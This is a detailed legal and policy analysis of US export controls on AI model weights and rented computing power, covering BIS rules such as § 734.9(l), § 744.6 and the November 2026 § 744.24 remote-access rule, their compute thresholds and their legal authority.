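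BIS added a warning sign for companies that rented out computing power to train a covered model for a customer from outside the partner countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. If the provider had not done this and the customer had sent the weights abroad illegally, BIS could have accused the provider of aiding the violation.

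### Can a licence stop a file?

Critics could reasonably conclude that BIS was applying a system designed for physical goods to information. At 10 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte file of model weights takes about 13 minutes to copy, and the copy has no serial number and doesn't pass through customs. A post-shipment inspection can show that a server is missing, but not that someone has copied a file.

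A licence requirement does little to prevent theft, because thieves won't apply for a licence. BIS addressed theft through storage conditions, which make extraction slow and detectable. The licence requirement works against deliberate transfers by developers. There are few developers at the frontier, and most have assets, customers or suppliers in the United States. A secret transfer would also involve employees who might report it.

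Foreign developers that relied on neither the exception nor approved status had no duty under this control to secure their weights, so a thief could have taken a model from a poorly protected Emirati cluster without the developer breaking any rule.

### Computing as a measure of danger

Training computation is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. They can also distil a large model by training a smaller one on its answers, which gives the smaller model much of the same ability with far less computation. A specialised model trained on biological data could pose a serious risk even if its training used well under 10^26 operations, while a large general model might pose little.

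The main reason to use computation anyway is that a company can estimate it before training begins and check it afterwards from its own records. Tests of dangerous abilities come later, and testers disagree about what the results mean. The moving threshold also took capability into account, but only to release models from control. It could not extend control to a small but dangerous model, so the control was more likely to miss a risk than to cover every harmless large model.

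### Foreign and open models

A control on American weights achieves little if buyers can get equivalent ones elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months. In a separate Epoch test that month, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

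BIS could repeat its argument that delay gives others time to prepare, since six months would let software companies use a closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable open one. Section 734.9(l) would also have applied to foreign developers who trained on controlled chips, so they could not have supplied closed models as easily. But neither point addresses developers that publish their weights, which BIS had deliberately left uncontrolled. This was the largest gap in the control, because the most capable open models in 2026 came largely from Chinese companies.

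If open models follow closed ones by about half a year, the moving threshold would have ended controls on most closed models within months of their completion. A licence could have become unnecessary while the application for it was still pending.

### Free speech

The constitutional question arose over encryption software in the 1990s, when academics challenged rules that required a licence to publish code online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court panel found that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get government permission before speaking, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

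Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because no person can read a trillion numbers and learn much from them. A developer could reply that weights express choices about what a model should value and say, and that researchers exchange them to discuss ideas. A court would probably accept that some transfers of weights involve speech, then ask whether the control targeted what the weights do rather than what they express. That approach usually makes a control easier for the government to defend, especially when national security is at stake.

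BIS avoided the hardest First Amendment question by exempting published weights. Developers could still release weights to the public, and the licence requirement covered only private deliveries of a product. Foreign developers would have had an even weaker case, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

### Closed weights since November 2026

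No company ever had to obtain a licence under 4E091 before the November 2026 rescission removed it together with § 734.9(l).

Closed weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, but they no longer have a classification of their own. Most would now probably be EAR99, the category for items that no specific code covers. An exporter of EAR99 weights still needs a licence for heavily embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, for most companies on the Entity List and for prohibited uses such as weapons of mass destruction. China is not one of the countries for which every export needs a licence, so a developer might be able to send closed weights without one to a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List.

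Other entries could cover some closed weights:

- Several ECCNs control technology "required" to develop or produce listed items, such as dangerous pathogens or missiles. The EAR limit this to information peculiarly responsible for a controlled capability, which fits a specialised model much better than a general one.
- ECCN 4D004 covers software specially designed to create, control or deliver certain hacking tools. A model that a company had built for that purpose might qualify, but a general model that happens to be good at hacking probably would not.
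- ECCNs 0D521 and 0E521 are temporary entries to which BIS can add software or technology that gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. In January 2020, the agency used 0D521 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images.

The temporary entries are the fastest way for BIS to restore a control on weights, because it can add an item to them before settling on a permanent classification. The government can also act against a single developer, as it did with an order to Anthropic in June 2026.

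These entries would help much less with weights made abroad, because a closed model trained in Abu Dhabi by an Emirati company is generally no longer subject to the EAR. As worded, the direct product rule for the Entity List might cover weights that a developer makes on Nvidia chips for certain listed companies, but BIS does not appear to have publicly used it that way. If an American developer copies its Emirati-trained weights to California, they become subject to the EAR, and a later shipment abroad is an export. If it sends them directly from Abu Dhabi to Singapore, US export law may not apply to them.

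The remote access rule partly fills this gap for China and the other D:5 countries. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is needed when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for companies from those countries. An Emirati cloud operator could therefore still need BIS's permission to train a model for a Chinese customer, but the requirement would come from its use of the chips. BIS has no equivalent of § 734.9(l) that would let it control the weights once they exist.

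## Controls on end use and on what US persons may support

BIS can still restrict training when the customer or the purpose is dangerous, mainly through the end-use controls in Part 744 of the EAR, although it can no longer control most model weights as such. Section 744.6 also restricts the work of US persons anywhere in the world, even when they handle nothing subject to the EAR.

### Weapons, armed forces and military intelligence

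The main provisions on weapons and military uses are:

| Provision | Restricted use or user | Items covered | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| §§ 744.2–744.4 | Nuclear explosives, rockets and drones, chemical and biological weapons | Any item subject to the EAR | Varies by weapon; worldwide for chemical and biological weapons |
| § 744.21 | Armed forces, national police and others who support military uses | Items on a BIS list, or any item for Russia and Belarus | China, Russia and a few others |
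| § 744.22 | Military-intelligence organisations and equipment that supports them | Any item subject to the EAR | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few others |

These controls add little where BIS already requires a licence for advanced chips. They matter more in a country such as India, where a supplier that could otherwise ship without a licence needs one if it knows the operator will use the chips to design biological weapons.

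The military-intelligence category covers only the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed forces, so China's civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, generally falls outside it. The restricted use is work on military equipment that supports such an organisation, and a general-purpose AI model does not obviously fit that description.

### What a company has to know

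Most of these controls apply only if the person who ships, passes on or repurposes an item has "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time. As elsewhere in the EAR, being aware that the use is highly probable is enough, and BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

Suppose a server supplier receives an order from a new Malaysian cloud company whose only customer is a Chinese institute that publishes research on missile guidance. The sales manager notices this and tells the staff not to ask what the servers are for. The supplier probably has knowledge of the purpose, although nobody has confirmed it. If nothing about the order had looked unusual, BIS's general customer guidance would not have required the supplier to investigate.

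Knowledge determines whether the supplier needed a licence. Criminal penalties also require a wilful violation, which is harder to prove.

### "Is informed" notices

An "is informed" notice removes any doubt about what its recipient knows. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the eCFR text of § 744.6 as of August 2026, sets out the procedure for US persons. BIS can notify a person directly, amend the EAR or publish a separate notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct an individual notice, and an oral notice must be confirmed in writing within two working days. A US person who already knows of a restricted use needs a licence even without a notice.

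BIS can issue these notices much faster than it can write a regulation. In August 2022, it told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, weeks before BIS published its first rules on such chips. In April 2025, it did the same for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 likewise went to a single company. WilmerHale reports that the remote access rule added another notice power, covering "specified" items for certain people or destinations.

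BIS also needs less evidence to send a notice under § 744.6 than to show knowledge, because a notice requires only that an activity "could involve" support for one of the restricted uses.

### Who is a US person, and what counts as support

For § 744.6, BIS defines US persons as US citizens, permanent residents, certain protected individuals such as refugees, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone in the United States. The definition covers an American engineer at an Emirati laboratory and a Chinese engineer working in California. It generally does not cover an American company's separately incorporated foreign subsidiary, but it does cover the subsidiary's American employees.

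ECRA directs the president to control what US persons do in connection with weapons of mass destruction and foreign military-intelligence services, according to BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). BCLP's *Don't Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons* notes that the weapons-related restrictions were several years old by 2021, and that the changes that year spelled out what "support" means.

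Without a licence, a US person may not support:

- the design, production, operation or maintenance of nuclear explosives, except in a list of exempt countries;
- similar work on missiles in Country Group D:4 or countries under a US embargo (E:2);
- similar work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere;
- whole plants for making chemical weapons ingredients, except in countries that belong to the Australia Group, an export control arrangement;
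- a military-intelligence use or user in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, or a country that the United States embargoes or designates as a supporter of terrorism.

Support includes moving, or helping to move, a foreign item that is not subject to the EAR while knowing that it is for one of these uses. It also includes "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit such a use. The regulation's examples include servicing, financing, storing and transporting goods, and negotiating a deal.

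Engineering a training run abroad can therefore count as support. An American who writes training code in Abu Dhabi needs a licence if she knows that the model is for a Chinese military-intelligence unit, even if the laboratory's chips contain no American technology. An American bank that lends money for the cluster also needs a licence if it knows the purpose. Under § 744.6, the work only has to be capable of helping the restricted use, but neither the engineer nor the bank needs a licence without knowing about that use.

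A separate Treasury Department rule, which took effect in January 2025, prohibits US persons from making certain investments in Chinese companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, even if the investor knows of no weapons or military purpose. The rule mainly concerns equity stakes and similar deals, so it would not normally stop an American engineer from taking a job at such a company.

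### Exclusions and gaps

Most of the exclusions in § 744.6 concern chip factories. In October 2022, BIS used its notice power to require licences from US persons who helped supply or service advanced chip plants in China, because such work could involve support for weapons of mass destruction. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, promptly told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. BIS later exempted Americans who work for companies in the United States or in a friendly country in groups A:5 or A:6, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of the employer. It also exempted clerical work.

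Neither exemption applies to the prohibitions on supporting weapons or military intelligence, so an American at a French AI laboratory must still comply with them. A narrower exclusion lets US government employees and contractors support military-intelligence users as part of their official duties. BIS refuses licences for work that would contribute materially to the listed weapons, and it presumes denial of applications to support military intelligence. Section 744.6 does not apply where another agency licenses or prohibits the activity, as the State Department does for many military services.

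The list does not include a foreign country's ordinary armed forces. Congress has since extended ECRA to US persons' activities relating to "specific foreign military, security, or intelligence services". BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed adding military end users, military production and intelligence agencies, but the August 2026 text included none of these. An American who helped a Chinese army logistics unit train a model on foreign chips would therefore mainly need to check the State Department's rules.

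### The May 2025 policy statement on training

BIS's advice that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR dated from January 2009, and the agency reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, which it described as an update to its earlier opinions, BIS (2025) identified three situations in which training AI models may require a licence:

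1. Someone ships advanced chips to a cloud provider or another party, knowing that the recipient will use them to train AI models for a company with its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.
2. Someone transfers chips that a cloud provider already has to a new user or use, knowing that they will train models for such a company.
3. A US person provides support, or performs any contract, service or employment, knowing that it will or may assist such training.

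The statement concerns suppliers, operators and workers, and does not classify renting out computing power as an export in itself. Its passage on US persons could apply to an American engineer at a Malaysian data centre or an American consultant who advises a Chinese developer from home.

BIS added the condition that a licence may be necessary when there is knowledge "that the AI model will be used for a WMD or military-intelligence" purpose. But the three situations mention only training for a company from Macau or a D:5 country. BIS also wrote that access to advanced chips for training "has the potential to enable" weapons and military-intelligence uses in those countries. A cautious company could conclude that knowing its customer is Chinese is enough to trigger the licence requirement.

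The text better supports a narrower reading, under which a company needs a licence only if it also knows about the weapons or military-intelligence purpose. The underlying regulations require that knowledge, and the potential for a use is much less than a high probability of it. Crowell & Moring also link the statement to the existing prohibitions on US persons and military intelligence. On this reading, an American cloud company could have trained a shopping model for a Chinese retailer in Malaysia without a licence under these provisions, unless it knew that a Chinese military-intelligence unit would use the model.

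The statement refers to a customer's headquarters but not its ultimate parent, so a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary might fall outside the literal wording. Section 744.22 does not cover some D:5 countries, such as Iraq and Libya, so BIS would generally have to rely on the weapons controls for customers there.

### Whether guidance can bind

The May 2025 documents "are not official rules", according to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded*. BIS cannot create a licence requirement by posting a policy statement on its website, and the May 2025 statement did not use any of the notice methods in § 744.6, so a company's legal duty still comes from the regulations.

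Guidance can nevertheless make a violation easier to prove. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* argues that the documents "confer 'knowledge'" on exporters, which can trigger licence requirements. This is partly right. After May 2025, a supplier could hardly claim not to know that Chinese developers train models in third countries. But a supplier cannot tell from a general warning what a particular customer intends, so BIS would still need evidence about that transaction.

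For foreign companies, the Entity List may be a greater threat than a fine. BIS wrote that it could add foreign parties to the list if they train models for companies from Macau or D:5 countries and those models could support weapons or military intelligence, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". An operator that depends on Nvidia chips might therefore turn such customers away without testing BIS's legal argument.

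BIS could have made the policy binding by amending the EAR, as it did for chip factories in October 2022. It had no specific rule on rented computing power until it added § 744.24 in November 2026. Whether that section applies depends on how much computing power a customer receives, so BIS no longer has to show that anyone knew of a military purpose.

### Red flags and the 10-megawatt marker

Separate BIS guidance of May 2025 listed several red flags for the diversion of advanced chips, including a customer that had received none before October 2022, when the controls began. Suppliers were also supposed to check that a buyer could legally operate at its stated address and had the infrastructure, such as a large enough power supply, to run the servers it ordered.

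Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* describes an additional review for data centres that can run advanced chips at 10 MW or more, because they might give countries of concern substantial computing power for training. At Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 10 MW would run about 6,700 H100s. At 30% of peak speed, these would take about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold would cover sites much smaller than a frontier developer needs. Meeting it does not create a licence requirement.

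Electricity is a useful warning sign because a supplier can check it before shipping, but it shows only what a site could do. The 10 MW marker does not distinguish a bank running its own models from a cloud company that rents its chips to Chinese developers, so the supplier has to ask about the data centre's customers. Under § 744.24, a data centre's failure to provide enough information about them is itself a red flag, according to the National Law Review.

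### Enforcement against AI developers

It is unclear whether BIS has ever penalised anyone under § 744.6 or the military-intelligence controls for helping to train an AI model. BIS can close investigations with private warning letters, so the public record may be incomplete. In November 2026, BIS urged companies that had violated § 744.23, an older end-use control on advanced chips, to disclose the violations voluntarily. Such disclosures could lead to cases involving data centres.

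BIS has used the Entity List against AI developers more openly. In January 2025, it added Zhipu, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, saying that its AI research advanced China's military modernisation. The listing restricts what suppliers can send to Zhipu, but it is not a finding that Zhipu broke the law. Zhipu has still developed strong models since then, including GLM 5.3 in 2026.

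### A US company's own commercial model

If an American company trains a frontier model in Abu Dhabi for its own customers, using chips that BIS has authorised, Part 744 does not require a licence for the run, whether it takes 10^25 operations or 10^27. The company's American engineers are US persons and training the model is a service, but the company has no restricted customer and selling a commercial model is not a restricted use.

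The hardest version of this case is a model that, according to tests during training, could help a biologist make a weapon. BIS could argue that further training is support, because § 744.6 covers services that "may assist" biological weapons anywhere. But the regulation requires the person to know that the work may assist an actual weapons use, and a model's general ability to help is not evidence that anyone is making a weapon. If that ability were enough, publishers of advanced biology textbooks might need licences too. BIS's argument would be much stronger if the company learned that a customer was using the model to make a weapon and kept serving that customer.

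BIS could try to avoid the question of knowledge by sending the company an "is informed" notice. BIS would still have to connect the training to a listed weapons or military-intelligence use, which would be much harder for an ordinary commercial model in Abu Dhabi than for an advanced chip plant in China. ECRA exempts BIS from most of the usual procedural requirements for federal agencies, so a company challenging the notice would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

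## The November 2026 rule on renting computing power abroad

Section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in a foreign data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. BIS can therefore stop a Chinese developer from renting chips in a third country, even for an ordinary commercial training run.

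### Why renting was outside the EAR

BIS's cloud opinions of 2009 and 2014 treated rented computing power as outside the EAR because the provider sends the customer no controlled item. BIS took a similar view of hosted software, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Letting foreigners use a program hosted on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

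This advice was reasonable when export controls mainly protected the hardware and the knowledge needed to make it, because a remote user learns almost nothing about how a processor works. But with the chip controls of October 2022, BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, and a developer ends up with the same model whether it owns the chips or rents them.

In October 2023, BIS required a licence for chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries, but it left the cloud opinions in place. A Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy H100s without a licence, but it could apparently rent 10,000 of them from a nearby company. The National Law Review reports that operators then built data centres in Southeast Asia to supply computing power to China. Some of those chips were probably also smuggled onwards, but renting them appeared to be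 legal.

### How § 744.24 works

BIS still attaches the licence requirement to a movement or change of use of an item. A company needs a licence if its transaction meets all of these tests:

1. **Item.** The transaction involves advanced chips (3A090), computers containing them (4A090), the related ".z" items, or software and technology for any of these. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is not covered.
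2. **Place.** The item is going to a data centre in any foreign country, including close allies.
3. **Customer.** The data centre serves companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Katten lists 24 countries in D:5, two more than other lawyers and the press have counted.
4. **Amount.** Those companies have access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the sum of the chips' TPP) at one data centre or across linked ones.
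5. **Knowledge.** The company making the transaction has "knowledge", in the EAR's sense, that the data centre is providing this access or will provide it.

Suppose an Indian operator buys 5,000 H100s for a site in Mumbai. India is in group A:5, so the chips' destination does not trigger a licence requirement, and at first all the customers are Indian. A year later, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese online retailer asks to rent 1,000 of the chips to train a chatbot. The subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China, and 1,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, so the operator needs a licence before it accepts. If the subsidiary wanted only 700 chips, with an aggregate TPP of 11.1 million, § 744.24 would not require a licence.

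The data centre's location matters because chips installed in the United States have not left the country. The location of the customer's staff makes no difference. The National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from a data centre in the United States.

Once a foreign site is above the threshold, the rule appears to cover all controlled items sent there, no matter who will use them. If the Mumbai operator obtained a licence to serve the retailer and then ordered 2,000 chips for a French developer, the supplier would need a licence for those too. Operators therefore have a reason to turn away large Chinese customers even when BIS might approve them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest.

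Amazon could send servers to its own subsidiary in Malaysia without the new destination licence, but WilmerHale notes that § 744.24 has no exception for data centres that American companies run.

No licence exceptions apply unless BIS provides otherwise. BIS will review applications case by case, a more lenient policy than it applies to most direct sales. A Chinese company that applied to buy 1,000 H100s for its own Indian site would normally face a presumption of denial, while a data centre that applied to rent the same chips to that company would not.

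### How much computing the threshold allows

Since an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, the threshold is equal to 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 chips. A restricted customer can therefore rent 757 H100s without triggering § 744.24, but not 758. The National Law Review gives these equivalents for other hardware:

| Hardware | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 758 chips |
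| AMD MI325X | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 5 racks |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 4 racks |

TPP counts operations multiplied by their bit length, so dividing by 16 gives the number of 16-bit operations. The threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. A frontier run of 10^26 operations would take:

10^26 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 133 million seconds, or about 4.2 years

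That assumes the chips always run at full speed. At 30% of peak, the rate used elsewhere for training runs, it would take about 14 years.

The threshold is therefore far below what a frontier developer needs, but it allows some serious work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 757 H100s could supply that many chip-hours in about five months. The DeepSeek figure excludes earlier experiments, which can take more computing than the final run.

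BIS had reason to set a low threshold because it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and a developer can serve many users with a few hundred chips. A low threshold also gives developers less to gain from dividing their work among several operators. But the rule covers ordinary business too. A Chinese carmaker that rents 1,000 H100s in Germany to improve its driver-assistance software is above the threshold, although its model may pose no danger.

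The threshold is based on the power of the machines a customer can access, rather than how much computing it uses. Renting 10,000 H100s for a day exceeds the limit, while renting 750 for four years does not, even though the longer rental could perform about a hundred times as many operations. Because BIS fixed the threshold in TPP, the number of chips it allows will fall with each new generation.

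### Counting customers and linked sites

If an operator rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each has access to 6.3 million TPP and together they have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule leaves unclear whether the operator must add the two amounts. The regulation refers to access for "companies" in the plural, which favours adding them, and a cautious operator would do so.

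BIS requires operators to treat linked data centres as one. Separate sites are linked if their network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as a single whole. A digital connection is enough, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by placing 400 of a Chinese customer's H100s in Mumbai and another 400 in Chennai if the two sites work together.

A developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of five unlinked operators without any operator exceeding the limit. Training one large model across those sites would be hard, but the developer could use each cluster to run a separate experiment or serve a different group of users. It is unclear whether sites count as linked if the customer's own software makes them work together.

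The rule also covers indirect customers. Access counts as being "for" a restricted company, in BIS's account, if the data centre's direct customer does any of the following:

- trains AI models for a company from Macau or a D:5 country;
- takes part in training such models;
- provides AI models to such a company.

The last item could affect developers with no Chinese owners. Suppose an Emirati developer rents 20,000 H100s in India, trains a model for the world market and sells it to a bank in Shanghai. On a literal reading, the Indian operator is providing computing power to a customer that supplies a model to a Chinese company. BIS probably did not intend one small sale to make the whole cluster restricted computing. But it is unclear from the law firms' accounts how to calculate what share of the 20,000 chips would count, or whether selling access through an API is the same as providing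 a model.

### What suppliers must find out

Server suppliers seldom know who will rent the machines they sell, so § 744.24 requires more of them for data centres than BIS's general customer guidance does. A supplier must obtain enough information about how the data centre checks its customers and be able to give that information to BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping.

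The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. This is wider than the headquarters and parent test that decides whether a customer's computing counts towards the threshold. For example, a Singapore start-up might have no Chinese parent company but have a Chinese founder who lives in Shanghai and controls the votes. Jones Day describes the restriction itself as covering companies that people in D:5 countries own or control. Holland & Knight suggests that BIS may be considering control when it decides who the ultimate parent is. Asking about control makes sense because BIS wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructuring and spin-offs, but operators are left unsure what to do with the answer.

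Operators usually know who pays for the chips and how many each customer uses. They often cannot see what a customer is computing or for whom, and many customers would object to that monitoring. Operators will therefore rely on contracts. Katten recommends clauses that forbid restricted use and resale and let the operator audit customers and suspend or terminate their service. A customer could still lie, but the operator would then have evidence that it did not know about the restricted use.

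### Chips already in place

In the Mumbai example, nothing crossed a border when the retailer's subsidiary asked to rent the chips. BIS still treats the operator's decision to serve the subsidiary as a transfer (in-country), because the chips change from a permitted end use to a restricted one. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the similar example of a chip that "never moves" after it is legally installed.

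Under a separate BIS provision, a data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before 19 November 2026 must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that applying by then is not enough. The EAR normally allow the government up to 90 days to decide a licence application, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not receive an answer until the deadline.

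BIS did not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman thinks it is reasonable to assume the term means more than 12 million TPP.

The larger legal difficulty is that a data centre has not exported, reexported or transferred anything since the rule took effect if it keeps serving the same customer on the same chips. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which prohibition in the EAR the licence would lift. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is that the data centre may "face future export restrictions". BIS therefore seems to rely on its control over the operator's next order of chips, which it could restrict without this provision.

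### The exception for recommender systems

Chinese-owned shopping and video apps also use large numbers of chips abroad to choose what to show their users. BIS exempted this work because it considers the risk to national security much lower. To qualify, a system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify.

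The word "exclusively" makes the exception narrow. If a video app used 2,000 H100s to rank clips during the day and to train a chatbot at night, the operator would need a licence. The same hardware can do both jobs, so the operator would have to trust the customer or look at its work to know how the chips are being used. A company relying on the exception must report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it carried out, so BIS will at least learn that these clusters exist.

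Katten found a conflict within the rule. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but BIS writes in the preamble, its introductory explanation, that operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. The text of a regulation normally prevails over its preamble, and elsewhere in the preamble BIS describes the exemption without a time limit. An operator should still ask BIS before relying on the exemption.

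### BIS's reading of "for an entity"

BIS also reinterpreted an older provision. Since October 2023, § 744.23(a)(3) has required a licence for advanced chips that are "for an entity" with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Most companies took this to mean chips that such a company would receive. BIS now states that the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" those cases. In its view, chips are also "for" a restricted company if that company:

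- bought them, directly or through someone else, even if another company houses them;
- is the only remote user of the data centre's computing power, or uses more than 50% of it.

BIS's description of the 50% test includes no minimum amount, so it can cover small sites that § 744.24 does not:

| H100s at the site | H100s rented to a Chinese company | Licence under § 744.24? | Licence under § 744.23(a)(3), as BIS reads it? |
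|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,000 (10%) | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 700 (14%) | No | No |
| 2,000 | 1,500 (75%) | Yes | Yes |
| 400 | 300 (75%) | No | Yes |

The two provisions differ mainly in timing, since § 744.24 applies from 19 November 2026, but BIS's reading of § 744.23(a)(3) would make some shipments illegal as far back as late 2023. BIS advised companies that had violated the older provision to disclose the violations voluntarily. The federal government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so even the earliest shipments could still lead to fines.

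General Prohibition 10, which BIS also relies on for Huawei's Ascend chips, could spread the consequences beyond the original supplier. If BIS is right, a Malaysian data centre used mostly by a Chinese company since 2024 may be full of chips that arrived illegally, and banks and repair companies that know this are also at risk.

Operators face a difficult choice about whether to apply for the 90-day licence, because they would be telling BIS in the application how much computing power a Chinese company has been using and for how long. If the company's share was more than half, the operator would be giving BIS evidence against itself and its suppliers. Katten recommends taking legal advice before making a voluntary disclosure.

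### Was this always the law?

Few law firms fully accept BIS's account. Morrison Foerster calls its statements about earlier data centre deals "contestable". Wiley writes that before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the hardware would need a licence. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says, more cautiously, that the existing rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access. The National Law Review mocks the idea that a prohibition had existed since 2023 without companies being able to see it, and notes that the 2023 rule never expressly included computing as a service.

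BIS can argue from the wording, since "for" is broader than "to" and chips in a data centre used only by a Chinese company are naturally described as being for that company. BIS could also say that its cloud opinions concerned whether the operator exports anything by providing a service, while § 744.23(a)(3) concerns whether the supplier needs a licence to ship the chips. A supplier can need a licence because of what its customer will do, even if the customer's activity is legal.

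But BIS's conduct makes it hard to believe it had held this view all along. In October 2023 it asked for public comments on how it might deal with Chinese companies' use of cloud services, which suggests it did not think the same rule already covered much of the problem. Its May 2025 policy statement also required a licence only if there was knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. That condition would have been unnecessary for any site that Chinese companies mostly used, since on the new reading the chips there already needed a licence.

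A court would probably not let BIS punish a company for failing to guess this interpretation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous, and not if the reading would cause unfair surprise. Constitutional due process also requires fair notice before a penalty. BIS would have a better case against a supplier that helped a Chinese company buy chips through a front, because companies could more easily have recognised that as a purchase "for" the Chinese company.

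### Does ECRA authorise the rule?

ECRA lets the president control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, whether Americans or foreigners carry them out. The law defines items as commodities, software and technology. Renting out a computer is a service, and most of the operators are foreign.

The best argument against the rule is that Congress considered services and authorised control of them only when US persons provide them for listed purposes. BIS uses that power in § 744.6. The new rule, however, requires foreigners to get permission for a service whose purpose may be entirely commercial. WilmerHale doubts BIS's authority on this ground, to the extent that the rule requires a licence for providing computing capacity itself.

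BIS can reply that the rule controls chips, and that the service only determines when a chip needs a licence. Under ECRA's definition, a change of end use is enough to count as an in-country transfer. BIS has long defined end uses by who benefits from them. For example, if a Chinese military-intelligence unit starts using a computer, the owner cannot avoid the EAR by leaving the computer where it is.

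The disagreement is then about what counts as a change in end use. A cloud operator could argue that its end use is renting out computing power, which stays the same when a Chinese customer replaces a German one. This argument is plausible for a site with thousands of customers who come and go each hour, but less convincing for a whole cluster rented to one developer for six months, since the developer decides what the chips do.

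The Remote Access Security Act would have settled much of this by adding remote access to the activities that ECRA lets the government control. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it had not become law when the rule took effect. WilmerHale infers from BIS's support for the bill that the agency thought it needed the extra authority. A court might not draw the same conclusion, because the Supreme Court declined in *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950) to treat an agency's request for legislation as an admission that it lacked power. The Court reasoned that agencies should feel free to seek laws that end disputes.

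BIS can control remote use more safely by putting customer-screening conditions in a licence, as in its January 2026 policy on sales to China (Federal Register, 2026). This works only for chips that need a licence, so it would not have covered the Mumbai site.

### What a court could decide

A court could uphold part of the rule and reject the rest, because BIS's authority differs between its applications:

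| Application | Likely strength of BIS's authority |
|---|---|
| New chips going to a site that serves restricted customers above the threshold | Strong, because someone is exporting or reexporting an item for a known end use |
| Chips already at a site that starts serving such a customer | Arguable, and dependent on what counts as a change in end use |
| Continued service to an existing customer on the same chips | Weak, because no new transaction takes place |
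| Penalties for past shipments under the 50% test | Weak for most companies, because of fair notice |

If BIS lost on the weaker applications, it would still have some influence over existing sites, because an operator that wanted new chips would have to satisfy BIS about its customers. But an operator that already had all the chips it needed could keep renting them to a Chinese developer until they became obsolete, which might be long enough for several training runs.

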